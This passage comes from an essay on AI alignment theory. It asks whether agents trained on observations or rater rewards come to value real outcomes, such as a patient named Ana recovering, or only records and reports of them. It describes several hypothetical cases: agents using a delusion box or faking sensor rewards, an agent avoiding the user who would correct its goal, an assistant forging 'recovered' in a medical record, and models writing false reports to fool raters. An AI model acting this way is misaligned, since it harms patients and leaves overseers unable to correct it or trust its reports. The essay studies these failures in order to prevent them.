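is largest, where |*q*| is the length of the program. The first factor rewards programs that make the history likely. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The second factor penalises long programs, which could fit the past by memorising it.

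The chosen program has internal states that the agent never sees. Let *z* be a possible history of these hidden states. In the second step, the agent works out how likely each *z* is, given everything it has done and observed, and averages utility over them:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *U*(*h*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all the *z* and *U* is the utility of a complete story about what happened, hidden parts included.

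For Ana's assistant, *z* includes whether she is well. The formula averages out latent variables as Wentworth's *u*′ did, so here too a record that reads "recovered" counts for less if the assistant typed it. The agent can tell the difference only because the typing is part of its history, which is why Hibbard insists that utility must depend on actions as well as observations. He also has the agent derive the function from a model it has learned, so its designers don't have to know in advance what each observation will mean.

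### A world with three hidden variables

Hibbard's first example is small enough to check by hand. The world has three hidden variables, each true or false, called *new*, *middle* and *old* here (Hibbard's *s*, *r* and *v*). At every step, *old* takes the previous value of *middle*, and *middle* takes the previous value of *new*. *New* becomes true if exactly one of *middle* and *old* was true at the previous step, and false otherwise, but at each step there is a 1 percent chance that it takes the opposite value.

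The agent sees *new* and *old* but never *middle*. Its delusion box is a switch that replaces both observations with any values it chooses. At every step the agent makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals *middle*, "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

Before the agent can pursue this goal, it has to discover that there is a third variable. During a training period, it sees a pattern of observations that usually repeats every seven steps. The same pair of observations can lead to different successors, so the two visible variables can't fully determine what comes next. The agent can also turn on the box for a few steps and turn it off again. The pattern has usually continued in the meantime, so some state outside the agent must have kept advancing while the agent saw only observations it had made up. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidate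 sets of rules against the seven-step pattern, and only the true rules fitted.

The agent in the example learns from observations alone that the world goes on when it isn't observing it. This is the most encouraging part of the example for anyone who doubts that a system given only observations could come to represent the world that produces them.

If the agent then chooses to blind itself, it lacks its most recent observations. The table, which follows from Hibbard's equations, gives the chance of a correct guess without them.

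| Recent observations missing | Possible errors that affect the guess | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.971 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 700 | 400 | 0.50 |

With three observations missing, two of the 1 percent errors can affect the answer. The guess is right if neither or both happened, because two errors cancel out, so the chance of being right is 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. With *n* possible errors the chance is (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2, which falls towards 0.5 as *n* grows. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives 0.99 for an agent that keeps watching, but his equations imply 1, because *middle* always equals the value of *new* one step earlier, which the agent has just seen.

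So the agent does not use the delusion box. Using it would gain nothing, because utility depends on the variable in the model and not on what the agent observes. It would also make the model less accurate, and the agent relies on an accurate model to increase its utility.

The contrast with an observation-based agent is sharper in Hibbard's second example. A single variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent has to predict the variable one step ahead and can always see it, unless the agent uses the box. An agent that watches the variable is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, which averages 0.875. The right-hand column of the next table shows what an agent would score if its utility came from matching the *observation* instead of the variable. Such an agent can program the box to display whatever it predicted.

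| | Matching the variable in the model | Matching the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Use the box | 0.5 | 1 |

This is a small dissociation test, because the two agents have the same abilities and knowledge of the world but make opposite choices.

### Where the construction stops

Hibbard proves his result only for these examples, as both he and Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, point out. The examples are also unusual, because nothing the agent does affects the hidden variables, and the variable it never sees is a copy of one it saw a moment ago. Ana's health, by contrast, is harder to infer, and her assistant can change it.

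The agent's reason to keep looking depends on chance. If the 1 percent error never happened, an agent that had learned the rules and knew the current state could predict *middle* forever without looking, though it would have no reason to use the box either. Hibbard answers that our universe is random, so no agent can stop needing observations. That seems right, but it isn't the main point for an agent that can act on the world. Ana's assistant has a better reason not to forge her record, because she would go untreated, so it would prefer treating her to forging the entry even in a world without chance.

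A more serious limitation is that the designers have to tell the agent which part of its model to care about, but nobody knows what the model will look like until the agent has learned it. In Hibbard's approach, the designers supply a description, perhaps in words or pictures, and an algorithm searches the learned model for something that fits. In the first example, "the environment variable that is not observed" fits exactly one thing. For people, he imagines a description such as "John Smith is healthy", which might match several things or nothing. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or goes on searching. Hibbard assumes that the matching algorithm exists, which means assuming that the pointers problem has already been solved.

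The matched variable is also part of the agent's model. In the first example, utility depends on the agent's version of *middle*, which matches the real one only if the agent learns accurately. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. Similarly, an assistant that cares about Ana but is wrong about a drug can kill her while trying to help her.

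Planning tends to make such errors worse, because a plan can look best where the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the true environment. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when an agent chooses from a large set of policies. Under a more relaxed definition, there is a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while avoiding the problem. State-based values therefore protect against faking the evidence but not against ordinary mistakes in the agent's model.

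As the agent learns, a better model would give it a better utility function, which could correct its earlier mistakes. But the change might look like a loss when judged by its current utility function, and Hibbard concedes in his book that the agent might then remove the updates from its own design.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to other utility functions and finds that some have no optimal policy. Suppose a treatment always works better if given a day later, but does nothing if never given. An agent that cares only about the final result can always do better by waiting one more day. To guarantee an optimal policy, the extension requires a kind of continuity, which roughly means that the distant future can make only a small difference to total utility.

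### Judging a plan by present or future standards

Hibbard's formula scores a future by what the agent would believe if it had lived through it. This resembles the belief-based values that led Ana's assistant to forge and forget. But Hibbard's agent can't plan to reassure itself, and it ranks plans as a state-based agent would, as long as the history *h* contains everything it has done, including any erasing, and it interprets *h* with its current model. Both conditions can fail in a physical machine that stores its history and its model in files it can edit.

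In his 2013 note, Hibbard explains in these terms why he doesn't take up methamphetamine. His world model predicts that as an addict he would stop valuing his health and his wife. He might be content then, but he values them now and judges that future by his current values.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this idea as theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, typing a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it types the command and then scores 1 whether or not it wins. A "realistic" agent scores the whole future by its present function. It foresees that it would play badly after the change, so it leaves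 the function alone. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function, but plans as though changes to itself would not affect its later actions. It is therefore indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident.

The theorem about realistic agents covers only changes to the agent itself. It doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the program that reports the state of the chessboard, which would be a delusion box. An agent can stay true to its present values and still tamper with the program if it values the report rather than the actual position.

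The same distinction applies when an agent is still learning what to value. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that treats its reward as evidence about the true utility function rather than as the thing to maximise. An agent that does only this still behaves like an ordinary reward-seeker. It keeps only the utility functions that would have assigned exactly the reward it received to the situation, so expected utility equals expected reward.

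In their example, the agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can also make its sensor report a reward of 1. If it loses and fakes this reward, it will conclude that losing is worth 1.

| Action | Value by the beliefs it will produce | Value by present beliefs |
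|---|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Lose and fake a reward of 1 | 1 | −1/3 |

The present-belief value of losing is ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓. An assistant that made the same kind of mistake might talk Ana's family into praising a bad treatment, then take the praise as proof that they wanted the treatment.

Everitt and Hutter restrict which actions the agent may consider. The agent has two sets of beliefs about rewards. One is about what its sensor will report, and the other is about what reward a situation deserves, given its uncertainty about the true utility function. It may take an action only if the two agree in every situation the action might lead to. In the example, the agent is certain that a faked sensor will report 1, but thinks there is only a one-third chance that losing deserves 1. Because these beliefs differ, it may not fake the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove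 that under this restriction the agent's value for an action reduces to the right-hand column. The agent can still learn from rewards, but it can't plan to learn something convenient. In their comparison, seeing milk in the fridge should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not.

They also tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions. The ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, every state the restricted agent could choose had an accurate sensor.

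The proof is limited in practice because it covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the two sets of beliefs to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Someone has to build them to do so, for instance by using a few situations in which the sensor is known to be working.

An appendix to the same paper gives an example of how a utility function can take the world state as its input and still reward tampering. The world state includes the state of the sensors, so the function can value what the sensors report. Everitt and Hutter therefore require utility to depend on the "inner" state, meaning everything except the delusion. Ana's record is likewise a physical thing in a hospital computer. An assistant could want that record to read "recovered", whether or not it ever saw the record again, and this would be a state-based value of the wrong sort. For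 Ana, it matters which states an agent values as well as whether it values states at all.

Everitt and colleagues later separated two kinds of tampering that this literature had treated as one. An agent can alter the function that calculates its reward, or it can alter the information that the function receives, as it does with a delusion box.

For the first kind, the standard remedy is to judge possible futures by the reward function in force now. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls this an elegant solution, but it can protect a bad goal as well as a good one. Everitt and colleagues show how in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. A visit to the user corrects the error, and a pair of tiles lets the agent change the function itself. They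 compare three agents:

- An ordinary reward-seeker uses the tiles to make both objects valuable and collects both.
- An agent that uses its present function, and foresees how a correction would change its later behavior, avoids the user and gathers rocks.
- An agent that uses its present function, but plans as if that function would stay in force, neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

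So the foresight that keeps an agent from corrupting its own values also gives it a reason to resist correction. If a hospital assistant had this foresight but had mistakenly been built to value records, it would resist engineers who tried to correct it.

For the second kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues recast Hibbard's proposal as a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input instead of its observations. They show that this works only if the function interprets those beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent stores 90 percent confidence that Ana is well as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and further training leaves it storing the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old encoding would now reward the agent for making her ill. An agent can also exploit a faulty reward function by getting itself into beliefs that the function misinterprets. And if no observation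 could reveal how Ana is doing, training a model to predict observations does not push it to represent her health.

### How far a language model resembles these agents

The theorems show whether an agent will use the box if it has values of a certain kind and plans perfectly. A language model may not meet either condition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) criticises the classical picture of a utility maximiser for assuming unlimited computation, since the agent has to update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of futures. It adds that a theory that could predict an AI's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without one, nobody can tell from a model's training which row or column of these tables applies to it.

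Language models begin by learning to predict text, but they differ from the prediction-seeker because they can't choose what they will have to predict during this stage. The passage about a patient's operation is already in the training text, and nothing the model outputs can replace it with an easier one. Training makes the model better at predicting the text it is given, but doesn't reward it for making the world more predictable, which is the purpose of the prediction-seeker's box.

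During the later stage of training by reward, a language model is more like Ring and Orseau's first agent, the reward-seeker. The model's outputs affect its score, and if it can edit the file that a grader reads, it has something close to a delusion box. But the reward-seeker observes its reward and maximises it by definition, while a language model may never see its reward, which usually goes only to the training algorithm. That training could produce a model that aims at high scores, or one that aims at something that went along with them, such as healthy patients.

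Small trained agents can also tamper with their signals when tampering isn't optimal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used PPO, a common algorithm for training by reward, on agents that could fill their own "satiation" signal, a stand-in for having eaten enough. The total reward available from this signal was strictly limited, and solving the task was the optimal policy in every setting checked. The trained agents relieved their needs and left the task undone, though a modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to bring them back to it. A proof that tampering is suboptimal is therefore weak reassurance about a trained agent, which may tamper anyway. Experiments are needed to show how language models behave when they can set their own rewards.

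Hibbard's agent needs a world model and a utility function that draws on it. The world model is easier to find. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that any agent that performs nearly optimally across a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, and that someone could approximately reconstruct this model just by querying the agent. The proof holds even if the agent acts partly at random and sees only part of its environment. To the extent that language models become general and capable in this sense, they will meet Hibbard's first requirement. The theorem doesn't address the utility function, and an agent that cares only about reports could also have a good world model, just as an expert forger of hospital records needs a good model of the hospital.

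The theory's protections are weaker for language models. Hibbard's agent would lose sight of the world if it used the delusion box, because it and its utility function depended on the same observations. Everitt and colleagues note that this deterrent disappears when the agent and its reward function have separate inputs. This is usually the case for language models, since the grader sees the finished answer or the edited record, while the model sees all the work that led up to it. The model can therefore mislead the grader without losing any information itself. If it has the right state-based values, the only restraint is that deceiving the grader wouldn't make Ana any better.

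The other difference is that Hibbard's agent can recognise its own forgeries from its history, while a language model may start a new session with no record of what it did in earlier ones. It will then probably believe a forged "recovered" in Ana's file, even if it cares about her health. To get Hibbard's result, the hospital would need to keep a log of the assistant's actions that the assistant can't edit, and show it that log whenever it opens her file.

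## What training on text can and cannot settle

In all of those results, a theorist wrote down the agent's values in advance, whereas a language model gets its values from training, which has two stages. Prediction training, on existing text, mainly shapes what the model knows. Reward training, on the model's own answers, acts more directly on what it tries to achieve, but raters usually see only a report of what it achieved.

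### Ten episodes in ten thousand

Suppose a developer uses rewards to train a medical assistant over 10,000 episodes (the numbers are invented). In each episode the assistant looks after a patient and writes a report, and a rater who sees only the report gives a reward of 1 or 0. In 9,990 episodes, whatever is best for the patient also makes the best report. In the other 10, the assistant can either do what helps most and report a disappointing result, or write a cheerful but false report. The false report fools the rater in 6 of these episodes and earns the reward, which an honest report would not. In the other 4, the rater sees through the false report and would reward only the honest one.

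| What the model cares about | Reward where report and fact agree | Reward where the false report works | Reward where the rater sees through it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,990 | 0 | 4 | 9,994 |
| Good reports | 9,990 | 6 | 0 | 9,996 |
| The rater's approval | 9,990 | 6 | 4 | 10,000 |

A model that cares about patients and one that cares about reports do equally well on almost all the training, and the few episodes that could separate them favor the one that cares about reports by 6 to 4. The model in the last row has also learned which falsehoods get past the rater, and it does better than both of the others.

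More data of the same kind makes this worse, because it turns a faint push towards reports into a dependable one. With 100,000 episodes, the split would be 60 to 40. If the rater caught half of all false reports, a split of at least 6 to 4 in favor of reports would happen by luck about 38 percent of the time, but a split of at least 60 to 40 only about 3 percent of the time.

A better rater helps. If false reports worked only 4 times in 10, the first two totals would swap places. The model that wants approval would still score highest, and any rater mistake it can predict gives it an advantage. With a perfect rater, it would tie with the model that cares about patients.

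These totals don't determine what the developer ends up with. Reward can reinforce only what a model tries, and an assistant that never wrote a false report in those six episodes would get no reward for one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) suggests that many current models finish reward training without learning some tricks that would have increased their reward, because they never happened to try them. A gap of 2 in 10,000 is also small enough for the model's starting point to matter more.

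### Yudkowsky's item 19

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more general reason for pessimism. In 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. In item 19, he argues that nobody knows how to use loss functions (the numbers that training tries to make small, such as prediction error), sensory inputs or rewards to point a system's goals at particular things in its environment. He argues that current methods can, at best, point them at fairly shallow functions of what the system senses and what reward it gets.

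A computer can calculate a loss only from data that reach it, and many different worlds could produce the same data. In Yudkowsky's example, no rule about what a webcam shows could guarantee that the people outside the frame are safe. In neighboring items, he adds that a system can earn a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it, and that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best prediction of their answers includes the errors. Finally, he thinks training corrects a model's wrong beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that happens to earn full reward in training and would be disastrous elsewhere.

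The webcam point seems right, and it applies to Ana's record as well. But it shows only that designers lack control over where a model's goals end up, not that they will end up on the record. Yudkowsky allows that a system's goals could point at its environment "by accident", as he thinks human goals partly do. In item 16 of his list, he also argues that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't produce a system that pursues that loss function. If that is true, training on reports needn't produce a system that pursues reports. Together, his two items support great uncertainty about the result more than any particular result.

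His contrast between beliefs and goals is the most useful part here because it roughly matches the two stages of training. Errors in predicting text push a model towards a better picture of the world the text describes, whereas a wrong goal can go uncorrected in reward training.

### Reporting what is there, or what a person would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turned this worry into a problem that people could try to solve. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of complicated machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the AI follows a given plan, and people pick plans whose forecast footage looks good. But if the diamond is swapped for a convincing fake, the footage looks just as good, even though the predictor must in some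 sense register the swap to forecast the footage correctly.

So they add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on easy cases, in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass:

- The *direct translator* finds the variables that represent the diamond in the predictor and puts them into human terms.
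- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every easy case, so they have the same loss. Their answers differ when a theft is too clever for people to notice. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies the mistake.

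Neither reporter has to care about the diamond. But goals can be ambiguous in the same way. A model could aim for Ana to be well, or for whatever would make a person conclude that she is.

The human simulator can be simpler to learn than the direct translator if the predictor's picture of the world is detailed enough. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, but those definitions get longer as the picture gets more detailed. The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, which doesn't grow in the same way. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. They imagine people in this world who see only how many cells are on in each large block, and who think in terms of moving objects. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object,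 so its length grows in proportion to the object's size. The rules these people use to follow objects grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the simulator is shorter than the translator.

Rewarding speed improves the translator's chances, because the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is and the translator can look up the answer. But it can also favor the wrong answer. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera so that nobody will ever notice a theft, and only later decides whether to steal. A reporter rewarded for speed may answer based on what people will believe, which the predictor can work out before it works out what happens to the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes another proposed fix, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator can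 get around this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the footage.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can imagine one plausible case that defeats it, however unlikely that case is. This is a sensible way to look for a method that always works, but the failures it finds don't show that training usually produces the human simulator.

A language model also differs from Christiano and colleagues' main example because its predictor learned from human writing. The predictor already has a detailed model of what people conclude from evidence, and a human simulator could reuse that model while adding very little length of its own. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility in an appendix but set it aside because training can favor the simulator even without reuse. For language models, reuse may matter more than the length of the definitions.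 But the direct translator can also reuse what the predictor has learned, if prediction training has already given the model a variable for how the patient is doing. Both reporters would then be short, and it is hard to say in advance which would be shorter.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved two theorems about this choice. In their setting, an evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess, and an honest answer is the one the model itself thinks most probable. They call a model that gives the evaluator's guess instead an "evaluation simulator". If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, then every model that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. In the invented example, this is the model with 10,000 points. The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes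 no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Honest models and evaluation simulators then earn identical rewards, so a training method that does not favor one equally capable model over another may produce either.

They also prove a general version for any two goals that call for the same behavior in training and different behavior outside it, which covers Ana and her record. Both theorems are about feedback on a model's answers and don't apply to predicting existing text. They also assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the pointers problem. The indifference condition leaves the most room for hope, because real training methods start from a particular model and make some changes more easily than others. The starting model therefore matters a great deal, and prediction training determines what it is like.

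### What predicting text teaches

Because human writing is full of lies, fiction and mistakes, a model trained on it has to keep the facts apart from what people write.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a model trained only on prediction. The model was continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. A reader of the reference will think Linda is mediocre. To write the next paragraph, a model needs to track David's ambition and Linda's ability separately from what the reference implies about her.

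*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies the same pressure in an artificial world where each subject has one true attribute. Each training example is either entirely true or entirely false, much as some speakers are more reliable than others. A model that detects a falsehood early in an example can better predict the rest of it.

The size of the advantage is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose 80 percent of examples are truthful, and in the rest each attribute is one of 100 wrong ones, chosen at random. A model that ignores reliability should give the true attribute a probability of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.002. Its average loss is

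−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.002 ≈ 1.42.

A model that has worked out from the first attribute whether the example is truthful has no loss on the truthful examples. It still has to guess among 100 attributes on the false ones, so its average loss is 0.2 ln 100, or about 0.92. Tracking reliability lowers the loss by 0.5 per prediction, a large improvement. The model can do this only if it has stored the true attribute separately from whatever the example claims.

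This works when something in the text reveals the falsehood. If every source repeats the same error, the best prediction is that error. A model that can distinguish true from false may also still write falsehoods. In the artificial world, when the model identifies an example as false, it uses that information to predict more falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the objectives used in training would lead models to produce errors even if the text contained none. Its researchers asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

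So far, though, the model has only predicted words that other people wrote, so training has given it no occasion to act for either Ana's health or her record. Heylighen (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because without those values they couldn't pick out what is relevant. That may be true, but people value good news as well as good outcomes, and the training text reflects both.

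### Does a model trained by reward want reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against the most obvious fear about reward training, that the model will come to pursue the reward itself. He defines a reward optimiser as a trained system that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He thinks such a system is only one of many things training could produce, and an unlikely one, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and doesn't automatically become something the system reasons about.

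Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot is presumably processing information about trash and cans as it does this, so the button strengthens its habits of finding trash and throwing it away. Later the robot learns that the button changes its habits. Turner thinks it would not seize the button, for much the same reason that Hibbard gave for avoiding methamphetamine. Pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons and leave the trash on the floor, which is bad by its present standards.

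Turner answers the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for liking reward, liking the goal and liking red things.

That reply answers the objection, but it also limits how reassuring the essay is here. A record that reads "recovered" correlates with reward at least as closely as a recovered patient does, and slightly more closely in the invented example. An assistant could have no interest in reward and still care about the record. Even the robot might value the trash being gone or its camera showing a clean floor, and the training Turner describes would strengthen either value.

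Turner acknowledges some of the essay's other limits. It covers a particular family of training algorithms, and he had not yet analysed what happens when a developer starts with a pretrained language model. Such a model has been trained on text about reward before it receives any, so thoughts about reward are already there for training to strengthen. He also grants that training on many different tasks could strengthen reward-seeking, since reward is what the tasks have in common. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees more broadly and holds that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no roundabout reasoning.

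*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* tries to accommodate both sides. It treats motives as competing for influence over a model's behavior and examines which would lead to behavior that training reinforces. Several motives do equally well for a coding assistant that is rewarded for passing tests and getting high scores from a scoring network. The assistant might want reward, or it might want something far in the future and cooperate for now to gain influence. It might also have several narrower drives, such as one to pass tests and another to get high scores. The motives the developer intended usually do a little worse, because some tests are faulty and some scores are mistaken.

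That needn't rule out the intended motive. Training doesn't fully optimize a model's behavior, so the outcome also depends on what was likely beforehand. The essay compares this to updating on evidence, where a hypothesis that starts out very likely can survive some unfavorable data. According to the essay, prediction training will probably have less influence as developers do more reward training.

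### A character who cares

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer an explanation for that head start. A model that predicts stories, letters and arguments has to learn to simulate a huge variety of characters. According to their persona selection model, reward training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, an AI assistant's behavior comes mostly from that character's traits, and the model simulating the character is more like an author than an agent.

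They argue that training would favor this because adapting an existing character is easier than building a new source of goal-directed behavior, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Nearly all of the later training consists of conversations in which a helpful and knowledgeable person could have given the desired answers.

Some of the best evidence that models draw on characters learned from text comes from unexpected side effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code that the prompts hadn't asked for, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if the training makes a model more likely to play characters who would sabotage someone's code. Training on much the same code didn't have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because a decent character would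 also write it on request. Researchers have also found internal features that drive the bad behavior and are active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

If this account is right, the assistant cares about whatever such a character cares about. Fiction and memoirs contain many devoted nurses, and hardly any of them would be satisfied by a forged chart. This is probably the best reason to expect care learned from text to be about people. The nurse's concern for her patient is already part of the character, so nobody has to build it from rewards. But human writing also describes flatterers, and officials who care only that the paperwork looks right.

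On the strictest version of the theory, training works like updating on evidence about which character is speaking, and each rewarded answer raises the odds of characters who would be likely to give it. The table shows how much the ten rewarded answers, six false and four true, would shift the odds between a devoted nurse and a clerk who only wants tidy charts. It assumes the clerk would write the false report 90 percent of the time in each of the ten difficult episodes. All the probabilities are invented.

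| Chance that the nurse writes the false report | Shift from six false reports | Shift from four true reports | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, because she would have to lie | 90⁶ towards the clerk | 9.9⁴ towards the nurse | About 55 million to 1 towards the clerk |
| 0.5, because she could easily be mistaken | 1.8⁶ towards the clerk | 5⁴ towards the nurse | About 18 to 1 towards the nurse |

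The other 9,990 episodes don't shift the odds. So the same six errors by the rater could be ruinous or harmless, depending on whether a caring person could have written those reports in good faith. Counting rewards, as in the first table, doesn't capture this difference. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, so the figure of 55 million shouldn't be taken literally. But the experiments with insecure code suggest that the apparent motive behind an answer matters.

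They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character accounts for. Reward training might instead add a simple mechanism for switching between characters. If a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to use whichever character holds a particular user's attention, even though none of the characters wants that. Similarly, a model might present a sincere nurse to one rater and one who tells comforting lies to another. The system as a whole would then work toward good reports, even though none of its characters cares about them.

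They also raise the possibility that the model simulates the author of a story as well as the Assistant in it. An author who wants Ana to recover can write that she did, but the Assistant is in the same world as Ana, where writing that she recovered wouldn't make her recover. A system that was partly author and partly Assistant could have both attitudes toward her recovery.

Reward training grew greatly in 2025, and Marks and colleagues haven't found that this made their theory less useful. But they expect that much more reward training could produce goals that don't belong to any character. It is also an open question whether a character's values would survive a great increase in ability.

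### Training cases that would separate people from reports

A training case can favor care for patients over care for reports only if it is a dissociation test, the model at least occasionally tries both the option that serves the patient and the one that serves the report, and the reward depends on the patient. Most ordinary episodes fail the first condition. In the invented example, the reward fails the last one whenever a false report fools the rater.

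One method that Christiano and colleagues consider would meet all three. A trusted person operates the diamond's security system and tries to fool the people watching. The operator then supplies the correct answer, so a reporter that only repeats what the watchers believe gets it wrong. A developer could do something similar with simulated patients, whose true condition is recorded in a file that the assistant can't see or alter. The assistant's reward would be based on that file, even when its report would have fooled the rater.

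Three such cases would reverse the totals in the first table, giving 9,997 to the model that cares about patients and 9,996 to the one that cares about reports. The model that wants approval is harder to outscore. If it can recognise the simulated patients, it will be honest about them and keep fooling the rater about the rest. If it can't, then whenever it has a chance to fool the rater, honesty earns more reward on average only if the file is more likely than the rater to decide the reward. With six chances to fool the rater in the ordinary episodes, the developer would need to add at least seven simulated episodes.

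Even then, the model might be honest because it cares about what the file says. The developer could use another check to separate the file from the patient, but its result would be one more report. So reward training can rule out particular reports as the thing a model cares about, but not all of them.

Stories don't have this limitation. A narrator can state that a nurse gave her patient the right treatment, that her chart looked worse for it, and that nobody ever found out. To predict what she does next, a model has to represent a character who cares about the patient rather than any record of him. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the text used for prediction training, and they cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of good AI behavior led to better-behaved assistants. A story aimed at this question would show an AI in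 a hospital where no one will check its work, choosing the treatment that works over the one that looks good in the record.

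## Human beings: what minds taught by the senses come to value

A nurse who quietly gives the better treatment is believable in a story because most readers have known somebody like her. She learned about patients through her eyes and ears, which never guaranteed that a patient who looked well was well. If she cares how her patients really are, then at least one kind of learning from indirect signals can produce state-based values. How could that happen? And do people care about how things really are as much as they think they do?

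### Genes can't look up the idea of a friend

*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) starts with a designer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the designer can't write a utility function that counts the trees in the AI's world model, because nobody knows yet which parts of the network will hold its concept of a tree, or in what form.

Turner argues that evolution, working through human genes, has the same pointers problem as a designer. A person's world model is probably in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and the cortex probably starts out with random connections. Even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person. Thoughts about death, family or being cheated therefore have no fixed location, so genes can't specify a circuit that fires whenever someone has them.

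Genes can, however, build circuits onto sensory nerves, because those nerves are in predictable places. Turner gives the example of a circuit that takes signals from the retina and triggers reward at the sight of a cute face. Yet parents also care about a child asleep in another room, whose face they cannot see. Turner concludes that such values come from fairly simple inborn circuits combined with general learning.

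Turner sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true. Genes may have solved the problem in a way that engineers could copy, or in a way they can't. Or genes never solved it, and human values form without any inborn circuit for recognising most of the thoughts involved. Turner favors the last. A rival idea is that the concept of a person always forms in the same place relative to the brain's visual areas, so an inborn circuit could detect it there. He answers that people born blind develop very different functional areas. The circuit would miss the concept in their brains, so if it were important, they would lose whatever it contributes to caring about others. He first put the chance that genes can reach several such mental events at under 4 percent, raised it to about 8 percent after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

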